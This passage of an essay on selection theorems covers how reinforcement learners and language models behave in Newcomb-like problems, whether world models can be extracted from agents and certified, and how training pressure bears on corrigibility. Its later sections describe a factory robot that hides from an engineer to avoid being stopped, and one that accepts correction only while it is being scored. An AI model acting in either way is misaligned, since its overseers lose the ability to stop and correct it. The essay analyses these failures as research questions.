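Uncertainty about the agent's goal makes prediction harder still. In the original example, the difference between the success rates that the AI expects from B and A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure shows a good result. The limits that Bellot and colleagues can guarantee then widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, the limits are −1 and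 1, which is the whole range of possible differences.

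## Which decision theory does learning produce?

MIRI's researchers asked how an agent should choose when somebody has already predicted its choice. The investigator asks how an agent that has learned by trial and error will choose in that situation. For some simple learning rules, a theorem describes the behavior that learning can lead to, whether or not that behavior performs well.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left the closed box empty.

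Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever is there. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, as does functional decision theory.

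### A learner that faces a predictor

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what standard learning algorithms do in such problems. It extends the Markov decision process by letting what happens next also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

Their example is a self-driving car. If the car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers treat it the same either way, and careful driving may be better. But once everyone knows that cars of this type are always careful, some drivers will cut in front of them. Careful driving then takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit.

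In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box is worth 5 and the closed box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the closed box, and fills that box with probability p. Taking only the closed box therefore yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5.

| Probability of taking one box | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Policy pays |
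|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Both boxes pay 5 more in every row, yet the best policy is always to take one.

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of how much each action pays and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each reward r, it adjusts its estimate Q for the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + αr,

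where α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 8, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 8.2. In problems with several states, the learner also adds the estimated value of what comes next. It occasionally tries actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong.

Suppose such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it almost always takes the action that looks best. Then each action it still takes must earn at least as much reward as any other action would, given how the environment responds to that policy. Otherwise the learner would see from its estimates that another action was better and move towards it. Bell and colleagues call such a policy strongly ratifiable, after an idea in philosophical decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a learner that settles on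 a policy earns 5 per round when it could have earned 10.

Causal decision theory recommends this choice, but the learner makes it without representing causes. It compares the average rewards of two actions and ignores how its own policy affects those averages.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, two actions each lose 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking the first action, and the first action earns 1 extra. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time and earns about 0.5. Since the first action always earns more, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24.

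A game can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, because neither player would gain by switching alone. Strategies that meet this condition form a Nash equilibrium, and in symmetric games against such an opponent, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is therefore to defect, even against a copy.

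Linda Linsefors, one of the paper's authors, suggested in the comments on *Selection Theorems* that the result counts as a selection theorem, and Wentworth agreed. The result shows that a particular kind of learning can't settle on the better strategy, whereas a proof that one strategy dominates another leaves the reader to assume that selection will find the better one.

### Learners that never settle

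The theorem requires a learner that keeps trying every action. If the learner stops experimenting, the actions it still takes must yield equal rewards, but an action it has given up may yield more. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, so a learner that gave up on taking both boxes too early could keep taking only one forever.

Some learners that do keep experimenting never settle on a policy. Suppose a learner takes the action with the higher average reward on 95 per cent of rounds and the other action on 5 per cent. It has mostly been taking one box, which pays 9.5 on average. When it tries both boxes, the expected reward is 14.5, so it switches. The predictor now predicts that it will take both boxes, which therefore pay only 5.5. After two more rounds, the average for both boxes is (14.5 + 5.5 + 5.5)/3 = 8.5, and the learner goes back to one box until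 its next experiment.

If we ignore luck in individual rounds, this learner ends up taking both boxes only about a tenth of the time. If its experiments become rarer without ever stopping, that share shrinks towards zero. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the learner never settles on a policy. A learner with the same rule that began by taking both boxes would usually continue, because it would get only 0.5 when it tried taking one. The learner's behavior therefore depends on how it starts as well as on its learning rule.

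In other problems, such as Death in Damascus, some learners can't converge on a policy. A man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is coming for him, and has predicted his policy and chosen a city accordingly. The man's best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that always gives most of the probability to whichever action looks better can't choose the two cities with equal probability, so it can't converge.

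A softmax learner can, because its probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. A temperature setting controls how strongly the learner favours the action with the higher estimated value, and the learner lowers the temperature over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which surviving is worth 10, dying in Aleppo is worth 5 and dying in Damascus is worth nothing. If the man flees with probability q, the expected value is 10q for staying in Damascus and 10 − 5q for going to Aleppo. These are equal when q is two thirds, which is also the best policy. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

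Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that, under their conditions, even a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to choose each action equally often, and learning pushes the learner away from that policy when it gets close.

They suspect, but couldn't prove, that the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A player that always chose rock would always draw and score 0. But when the learner mostly plays rock, its opponent does too, so paper looks better. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors looks better, and so on. In their simulations, the learners kept switching between the three.

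### Rewarding whole policies

The answer changes if the learner assigns values to policies instead of actions. "Always take one box" earns 10 and "always take both" earns 5, so a learner that tries each for long enough will choose one box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners come to choose the available policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

Selection among whole robots can have the same effect. If a designer tests a thousand controllers, and the predictor responds to each controller's own policy, the controllers that take one box will score highest. But suppose the predictor knows only how controllers of this type behave on average, as other drivers might know only the reputation of a make of car. The closed box is then full equally often for every controller, and those that take both boxes score 5 more. Selection would favour them, even though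 the closed box would be full less often for everyone as they spread.

What the agent learns also depends on what the predictor predicts. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary decision process, so a standard value-based learner will learn to take one box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the program will choose.

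Sometimes the reward comes from a person's judgement rather than from the boxes. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. For example, an overseer who can't see into the closed box might reason causally and score taking both boxes 5 points higher than taking only the closed one. An agent that chose the action with the higher score would then take both, even if the predictor nearly always predicted its action correctly.

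Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented a learner for these problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and chooses what does best under the least favourable one. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far it is a proof of concept for problems with a single state.

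### What language models choose

Unlike all these learners, language models have been trained on what philosophers wrote about Newcomb's problem. They may repeat an argument from that writing without having learned anything from interacting with predictors.

Oesterheld and others asked earlier models about such problems and found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes toward evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first establishing this trend and quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same trend.

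Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the answer given by evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory often gives the same answers as evidential decision theory, and Cooper thought that it did on 13 of these questions, so a preference for functional decision theory wouldn't explain the model's answers to those 13. Cooper set aside 16 other questions because they also measured something else. One asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave more as causal decision theory prescribes. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer but may only reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

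Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma in which they were told how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity, but in none at 100 per cent. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random throughout.

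The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. Other models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to guess what it would do otherwise, which affects how high the score must be to favor cooperating. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the other player otherwise defects whatever the model does, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the similarity exceeds one third. If it otherwise does the opposite of what the model does, the similarity has to exceed five sevenths.

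The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the good of both players. But some of their cooperation is hard to justify under any decision theory. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

Further training can move a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning in such games made Kimi K2.6 call causal decision theory correct 3.4 times as often, over 1,000 samples. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not had this training, each preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The change in Kimi fits Bell and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that a learner that rates single actions will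 defect against a copy of itself. However, the theorem is about behaviour rather than opinions, and Bell and colleagues did not study language models.

These results don't settle which decision theory is right. A one-boxer can point out that the value-based learner earns 5 when it could earn 10. A causal decision theorist can answer that the learner did the best it could with the boxes in front of it, and that the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to choose badly. Both can accept every theorem that Bell and colleagues prove. Philosophers also still disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable.

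## Can a theory of selected agents guide what to build?

In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Rohin Shah first wrote that the theorems are useful because developers can use them to work out the likely properties of the agents they build. Wentworth replied that this summary left out applying the theorems to people, which he expected to be the most important use. Shah then wrote that the theorems could supply assumptions that help machines learn human values, and that developers could also use them to predict the properties of agents they build by accident.

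A machine that learns values from behaviour needs assumptions because different values can lead to the same choice. Robson's animal, for example, can tell only whether a meal is above or below a threshold, and the threshold rises when food is plentiful. In a good season, it picks at random between a 10-gram meal and a 30-gram one. In a bad season, it takes the larger. An observer who assumed that the animal never makes mistakes would conclude that it cared about the difference only in bad seasons, while one who knew how selection shapes such senses would conclude that it always wanted more food. Wentworth hopes for similar assumptions about people. He adds that a theorem about how goals are embedded in a physical system could let researchers learn from the structure of the brain as well as from behaviour.

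For agents built by accident, Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is that researchers don't know what kind of thing to look for inside a trained network. A theorem could describe it and show which training pressures tend to produce it. Shah found this plausible, but was more excited about studying the particular ways developers might reach advanced AI than about abstract models of agents.

### Should developers build the model in?

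Because general agents can't avoid learning a world model, Richens and colleagues favour building one in explicitly, which can let agents learn from less data and let people inspect what they have learned. Their theorem doesn't show whether this approach is the most efficient way to learn a world model.

*World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reports that in the standard setting with finitely many states, there is no fundamental gap between what model-based and model-free methods can learn from the same amount of data. It claims that models do have an advantage over imitation when many tasks share one environment. Suppose the factory has 50 jobs and 100 recordings of an expert doing each. A robot that imitates the experts learns each job from 100 recordings. A robot that explores and builds a model can combine what it learns during all 50 jobs, because bolts behave the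 same way in each. For a single job, imitation usually needs less data.

The usual objection to explicit models is that errors in the model lead to errors in the plan. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this model bias and notes that model-free methods avoid it because they don't predict many steps ahead. If a robot's model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict all ten steps of a plan correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

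Two recent experiments removed this problem by giving agents a perfect model of their environment. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models that process both images and text on tasks such as Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of its environment and see the result. Most of the models did slightly worse on average with this option, except for the GPT-5 family. Some agents used the copy less than 1 per cent of the time. Within the GPT family, larger models used it less than smaller ones. The Llama models used it most but gained little. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores are dated.

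Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, studied agents that operate ordinary desktop software. At each step, a language model proposed three actions and then, acting as a judge, chose one. In some runs, the judge first saw real screenshots of each action's result, which the researchers obtained by saving the computer's state, trying the action and restoring the state. In some runs, the agent also had a tutorial for its task. These are the percentages of 360 tasks that one model completed within 50 steps.

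| | No look-ahead | Perfect look-ahead, two steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| No tutorial | 47.4 | 50.6 |
| Tutorial | 57.4 | 57.7 |

The tutorial helped three times as much as perfect foresight, and once the agent had the tutorial, foresight added almost nothing. When the researchers used another AI model to classify 2,116 failures by agents with perfect foresight, the most common cause was that the agent couldn't tell whether it had finished the task. A judge that doesn't recognize success can't choose the action that leads to it, even with perfect foresight. All the agents came from one family of models. Nobody had trained the judges to use predictions, so a trained judge might benefit more from them.

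In a third study, an explicit model was very useful to the agent's designer rather than to the agent itself. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments, including StarCraft battles and small grid worlds. This code contains the exact transition rules and rewards. The coding agent read it, wrote a program to choose actions, and in some tasks revised the program after watching it run. Zhang and colleagues report that these programs matched or beat policies from conventional reinforcement learning, with far less experience of the environment. Their count of experience excludes what the language model learned in training, which may include a good deal about these well-known benchmarks. The method also relied on source code, which a real factory does not have.

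The finished programs run without the language model, and they don't need to contain a world model, since each one only has to do well at its own task. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that can achieve many goals. A developer therefore has some choice about where to keep knowledge of the environment: in the agent's network, a simulator, a tutorial, or a designer that finishes its work before the agent starts. A separate world model seems most worthwhile when many tasks share an environment, somebody can check the model, and the rest of the agent has learned to use it.

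### Extracting a model and certifying parts of it

Several proposals for AI safety require a predictive model of the agent's environment, so that people can check a plan before the agent carries it out. But capable agents may work in environments that nobody knows how to model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent. They point out that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when the agent becomes more likely to find harmful ways of scoring well.

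Suppose the factory robot plans to turn a wrench 100 times, and an inspector wants to know how likely the wrench is to slip and hit the camera. The true probability is one in 1,000 per turn, so the risk for the whole plan is about 10 per cent. Even with an optimal robot and goals of depth 101, the inspector could calculate a risk of anything from zero to 42 per cent. The range is this wide because the theorem is least informative about rare events, which are usually the ones an inspector worries about most.

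An inspector can use an extracted model to work out what a plan would do. To predict which plan the robot will choose next, the inspector would also need to know how the robot uses that information.

Another difficulty is that the guarantee assumes a limit on regret for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent of a common type, deterministic and responding only to the present state and the goal, can stay within such a limit as goals get longer. A small weakness can grow over many steps. If a robot is 95 per cent as likely as the best policy to complete some step, and a goal requires that step 60 times in a row, the robot is less than 5 per cent as likely as the best policy to achieve the goal.

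Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Suppose again that turning the wrench loosens a bolt with probability 0.7. The investigator asks the robot to bet on exactly r successes or exactly r + 1 successes in ten turns, for each r from 0 to 9. An optimal robot picks the higher number up to r = 6, because seven successes are more likely than six. At r = 7 it picks the lower number, because eight are less likely than seven. The investigator estimates the probability as

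(r + 0.5)/(n + 1) = 7.5/11 = 0.68,

where r is the first value at which the robot picks the lower number and n is the number of turns. If the permitted regret is 0.1, these bets are consistent with a probability between 0.61 and 0.75. The true value lies in that range, so the transition gets a certificate. A robot that bet as if the probability were 0.4 would switch at r = 4. Its bets would be consistent with a range from 0.34 to 0.48, and the transition would not get a certificate.

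For certified transitions, the error of the estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With 100 turns, a regret limit δ of 0.01 and a true probability P of 0.5, this comes to less than 0.008. Lu and colleagues report that their guarantee is several times tighter than the one from Richens and colleagues' main formula. Part of the improvement comes from comparing against that formula, since Richens and colleagues also have a tighter bound for agents with low regret.

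To show how the certificates could be used, Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door at certified positions, and a pen and paper at positions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The agent planned with an explicit model built from a random walk, so the certificates may mostly have separated places it had explored from places it hadn't, though that is still useful to know before sending it somewhere.

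To decide whether 0.7 lies in the certificate's range, however, the investigator has to know from a simulator, records or measurement that the true probability is 0.7. Lu and colleagues accept this requirement and call the result a scoped audit. They also prove that omitting the outside check would be risky. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always some incorrect model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good performance, so behaviour alone can make a confused agent look like a competent one in a different factory.

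This makes the two tools hard to combine where people would most like to, because extraction is most valuable in environments that people can't model, and certification requires them to have already modelled the relevant part. A developer could certify an agent on the transitions that people understand and treat the result as evidence about the rest, but neither theorem supports that extrapolation.

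### Leaving things out of training

A developer who worries about what an agent might know or plan could try to train it so that it never needs that knowledge or planning. Richens and colleagues' theorem about immediate goals suggests rewarding the agent only for what happens in the next step. Another option is to keep its tasks narrow.

Training an agent only on short tasks can make it worse at longer ones. Suppose that tool A loosens a bolt with probability 0.9 but damages the thread, so that the next step of the repair works only half the time. Tool B loosens the bolt with probability 0.8, and the next step then works 90 per cent of the time. A robot trained only on immediate results chooses A and completes the repair with probability 0.45, compared with 0.72 for B. Its regret, measured as the shortfall relative to the better choice, is 0.375, and further training on immediate results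 will not reduce it.

The owner could fix this by giving the robot more credit for choosing B, but only if the owner knows about the thread. The tutorials in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment supplied foresight in a similar way. On scientific software, a tutorial raised one model's success rate from 18 to 40 per cent. An agent with little foresight might therefore remain useful if something else supplies the plan, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test agents trained on short tasks. In their experiment, a search-equipped language model wrote 69 per cent of the tutorials for everyday software and all of those for scientific software. Another AI was therefore often doing the planning, but it wrote its plans down where people could read them.

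Hubinger and colleagues' simplified model of training gives a rough idea of how much performance a developer would lose by forbidding search, if that were possible. In the earlier example, training has 100 units of improvement to divide between search and specific rules. With four kinds of situation, the best division improves performance by 26 in each, while a system with no search improves by 25. With 20 kinds, the figures are 10 and 5. Forbidding search would therefore lose very little on a narrow task but half the improvement on a broad one, unless the developer doubled the training budget. These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how well search works, but it is plausible that avoiding general-purpose methods reduces performance most when customers want a system that can handle many kinds of task.

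Competition would make this disadvantage hard to accept. Levine describes how it leads people to delegate work to technology they don't understand, such as a trading program whose creators can't explain why it makes money. People who refuse lose out over time to those who delegate, so selection acts on developers as well as on their agents.

Even a developer who accepts this trade-off gains less than it might seem, because an agent trained on immediate goals may know transition probabilities even though it doesn't need them. For example, a language model that has read about bolts and threads will still know about them after it is rewarded for using a wrench.

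Leaving a goal out of training doesn't keep an agent from acquiring the knowledge needed to achieve it. Suppose the owner never asks the robot to disable the fire alarm, but does train it on many harmless goals that involve the alarm's switch. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning some sets of simple tasks requires enough knowledge, in principle, to work out how to do any other task. Somebody could then extract the transition probabilities for the switch and use them to plan how to disable the alarm. If no task or record ever involves the room with the alarm in it, the robot has no need to learn how the alarm works and no experience to learn it from. A developer who wants to keep an agent ignorant of a subject should remove it from training altogether, which is practical for one room but very difficult for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

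Lu and colleagues suggest concentrating training on bottlenecks, the few transitions that most successful plans have to pass through, such as logging in to a website or unlocking a door. They aim to enlarge the set of transitions on which the agent earns a certificate. A cautious developer could instead use the same analysis to choose which transitions to leave out of training.

### Who chooses the interface?

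People who want to understand or direct an agent need some way to read its goals and beliefs. Charlie Steiner and Wentworth disagreed about whether to choose the form of a model by what we want from it. Their dispute began when Steiner asked how a selection theorem would help two imaginary people settle their differences. Person A wants a function that ranks a human's possible actions. Person B wants a utility function, a model of the world for it to refer to, and a statement of where it is valid.

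Wentworth expected both Person A and Person B to start from whatever structure the theorems suggested. Person A could compute a ranking from it. Person B would probably give up on the utility function, or else compute one as an approximation and work out where it holds. For John and David's pizza committee, for example, a utility function that gives mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2 correctly predicts that they will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but no number for anchovy fits their choices. Someone who didn't know that the function is valid only for mushroom and pepperoni would be misled about anchovy.

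Steiner still preferred to start from what people want, but he doubted that imposing readable parts on a model would work. He expected that, with enough computing power, training would still encode an accurate simulation of the human in the parameters. He proposed a different method of inference that changes the balance between a model's complexity and its errors.

Wentworth is right about existing systems, because asking for a number doesn't make a system contain one. But a developer can also change the system. Zhang and colleagues required their coding agent to deliver an executable program, so they could read the rules each policy used to choose its actions. Levine points out that two AIs can behave the same way although one is easier to understand. Selection for behaviour alone won't favour the more readable one, so a developer who wants it has to restrict the candidates or reward readability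 separately.

The interface people want may also sometimes fit without that effort. Levine describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that translate into each other. If a machine's model and a person's model both met these conditions, the person's concepts would have counterparts in the machine. This would be a theorem about which questions one can sensibly ask, and it would address both Steiner's and Wentworth's points for the concepts it covered.

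### The normative objection

A theory of selection could succeed completely and still not tell anyone what to aim for. In Levine's example, the owners of a content recommendation system want it to benefit users, but they never define "benefit", and they measure success by how long people stay on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or anxious can score well because it holds their attention. A good theory of selection might have predicted this, but it would not have defined "benefit". Levine leaves it to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics to decide what AI ought to do.

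The objection is stronger for properties that selection may work against, such as corrigibility. This conflict can arise without any theorem about expected utility. Suppose an engineer stops each factory robot for adjustment on one day in 20, and the owner keeps the robots that do the most work. A robot that hides from the engineer works all 20 days instead of 19, so selection favours hiding unless the adjustment makes up for the lost day.

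The owner could count a stopped day as a full day's work. Both robots then score 20, and selection favours neither. If a stopped day counts as a day and a half, the robot that accepts the stop scores 20.5 and wins, but a robot that provokes the engineer into stopping it every day scores 30. The owner has to find some other way to reward accepting a stop without rewarding being stopped. Even then, the owner can't tell from the score whether a robot always accepts correction or does so only while it is being scored.

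The owner also can't use present theory to predict which of these robots a given training procedure will produce. Levine points out that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't end up pursuing it, especially in new surroundings, and writes that a theory able to predict an agent's motivations from its training would be an important advance. Until such a theory exists, the conclusion that "selection favours this" will often be about an agent's scores and leave its motives open.

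A defender of selection theorems can reply that a target nobody can train towards doesn't guide anyone either. If a philosopher wrote down exactly how a corrigible robot should behave in every situation, the owner's training would still favour the robot that hides, and the document wouldn't explain how to change that. The arithmetic of the stopped days is at least a start, because it shows which scores fail and why. DragonGod also sees no fundamental difficulty in proving that selection for some objective reliably produces a safe property. But the document is still needed, because without it nobody would know that hiding was the failure.

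### Specifying something that an agent can learn

Some researchers work on both halves together. Thornley's proposal for shutdown specifies an unusual property, a preference gap between stopping early and running on, and addresses how to train an agent to have it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, turned this combination into a general programme in 2018. Her learning-theoretic agenda specifies what an ideal agent should achieve, as MIRI's early work did, but uses only standards that an agent could meet by learning.

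The agenda starts from a set of possible environments, without telling the agent which one it is in. For an environment μ, let V*(μ) be the highest average reward that any policy could earn there, and V(π, μ) what the agent's policy π earns. Regret is the difference,

V*(μ) − V(π, μ).

Both averages discount the future by a factor γ for each step. Kosoy considers what happens as γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. An agent that has to waste its first ten steps finding out where it is loses about 10 per cent of the total when γ is 0.99, but only 0.1 per cent when γ is 0.9999. A set of environments is learnable if an agent can make its regret approach zero in all of them as γ approaches 1.

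The lift with unlabelled buttons is learnable because a robot that presses the wrong one can try again. Suppose instead that a new machine has two levers. In one possible factory, the left lever starts the machine and the right lever destroys it. In the other, the levers are reversed. If the robot pulls the left lever first with probability q, it loses everything with probability 1 − q in the first factory and q in the second. One of these probabilities is always at least a half, however long the robot has to learn. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps. A set of environments with unknown traps is generally not learnable, so no training could meet a standard that demanded low regret there. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot can always return to any state.

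Kosoy's solution keeps the standard and changes the set-up. In delegative reinforcement learning, which she published in 2019, the agent may hand a decision to an adviser. She assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap and takes the best action at least some small fraction of the time. The robot can then let the engineer go first, see which lever starts the machine, and pull that lever itself from then on. Kosoy proved that such an agent can achieve low regret even with traps, provided the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent has finitely many possibilities to consider.

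This bears on the robot that hides from the engineer. In a factory with hidden traps, a robot that never consults anyone will eventually wreck something, so asking for help improves its score. But once the robot has learned where the traps are, handing over decisions no longer improves its score, and under the theorem it has no reason to continue. It would also have no reason to consult an engineer about what the factory ought to produce, because the reward is fixed from the start.

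The agenda also has to deal with a world too complicated to appear on any list of possibilities. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this purpose, and it is the theory behind the learner that Aryal and colleagues tried on Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities, such as how bolts behave, and leave everything else open, so the agent's worst-case guarantee holds whatever the rest of the world is like.

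Kosoy's proof about advisers covers an algorithm that she constructed, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would find an agent with the same guarantee. But it suggests a test. A developer could train agents in simulated factories with hidden traps and an engineer they can ask, then move them to a factory with new traps and count how often they ask the engineer before pulling a lever.
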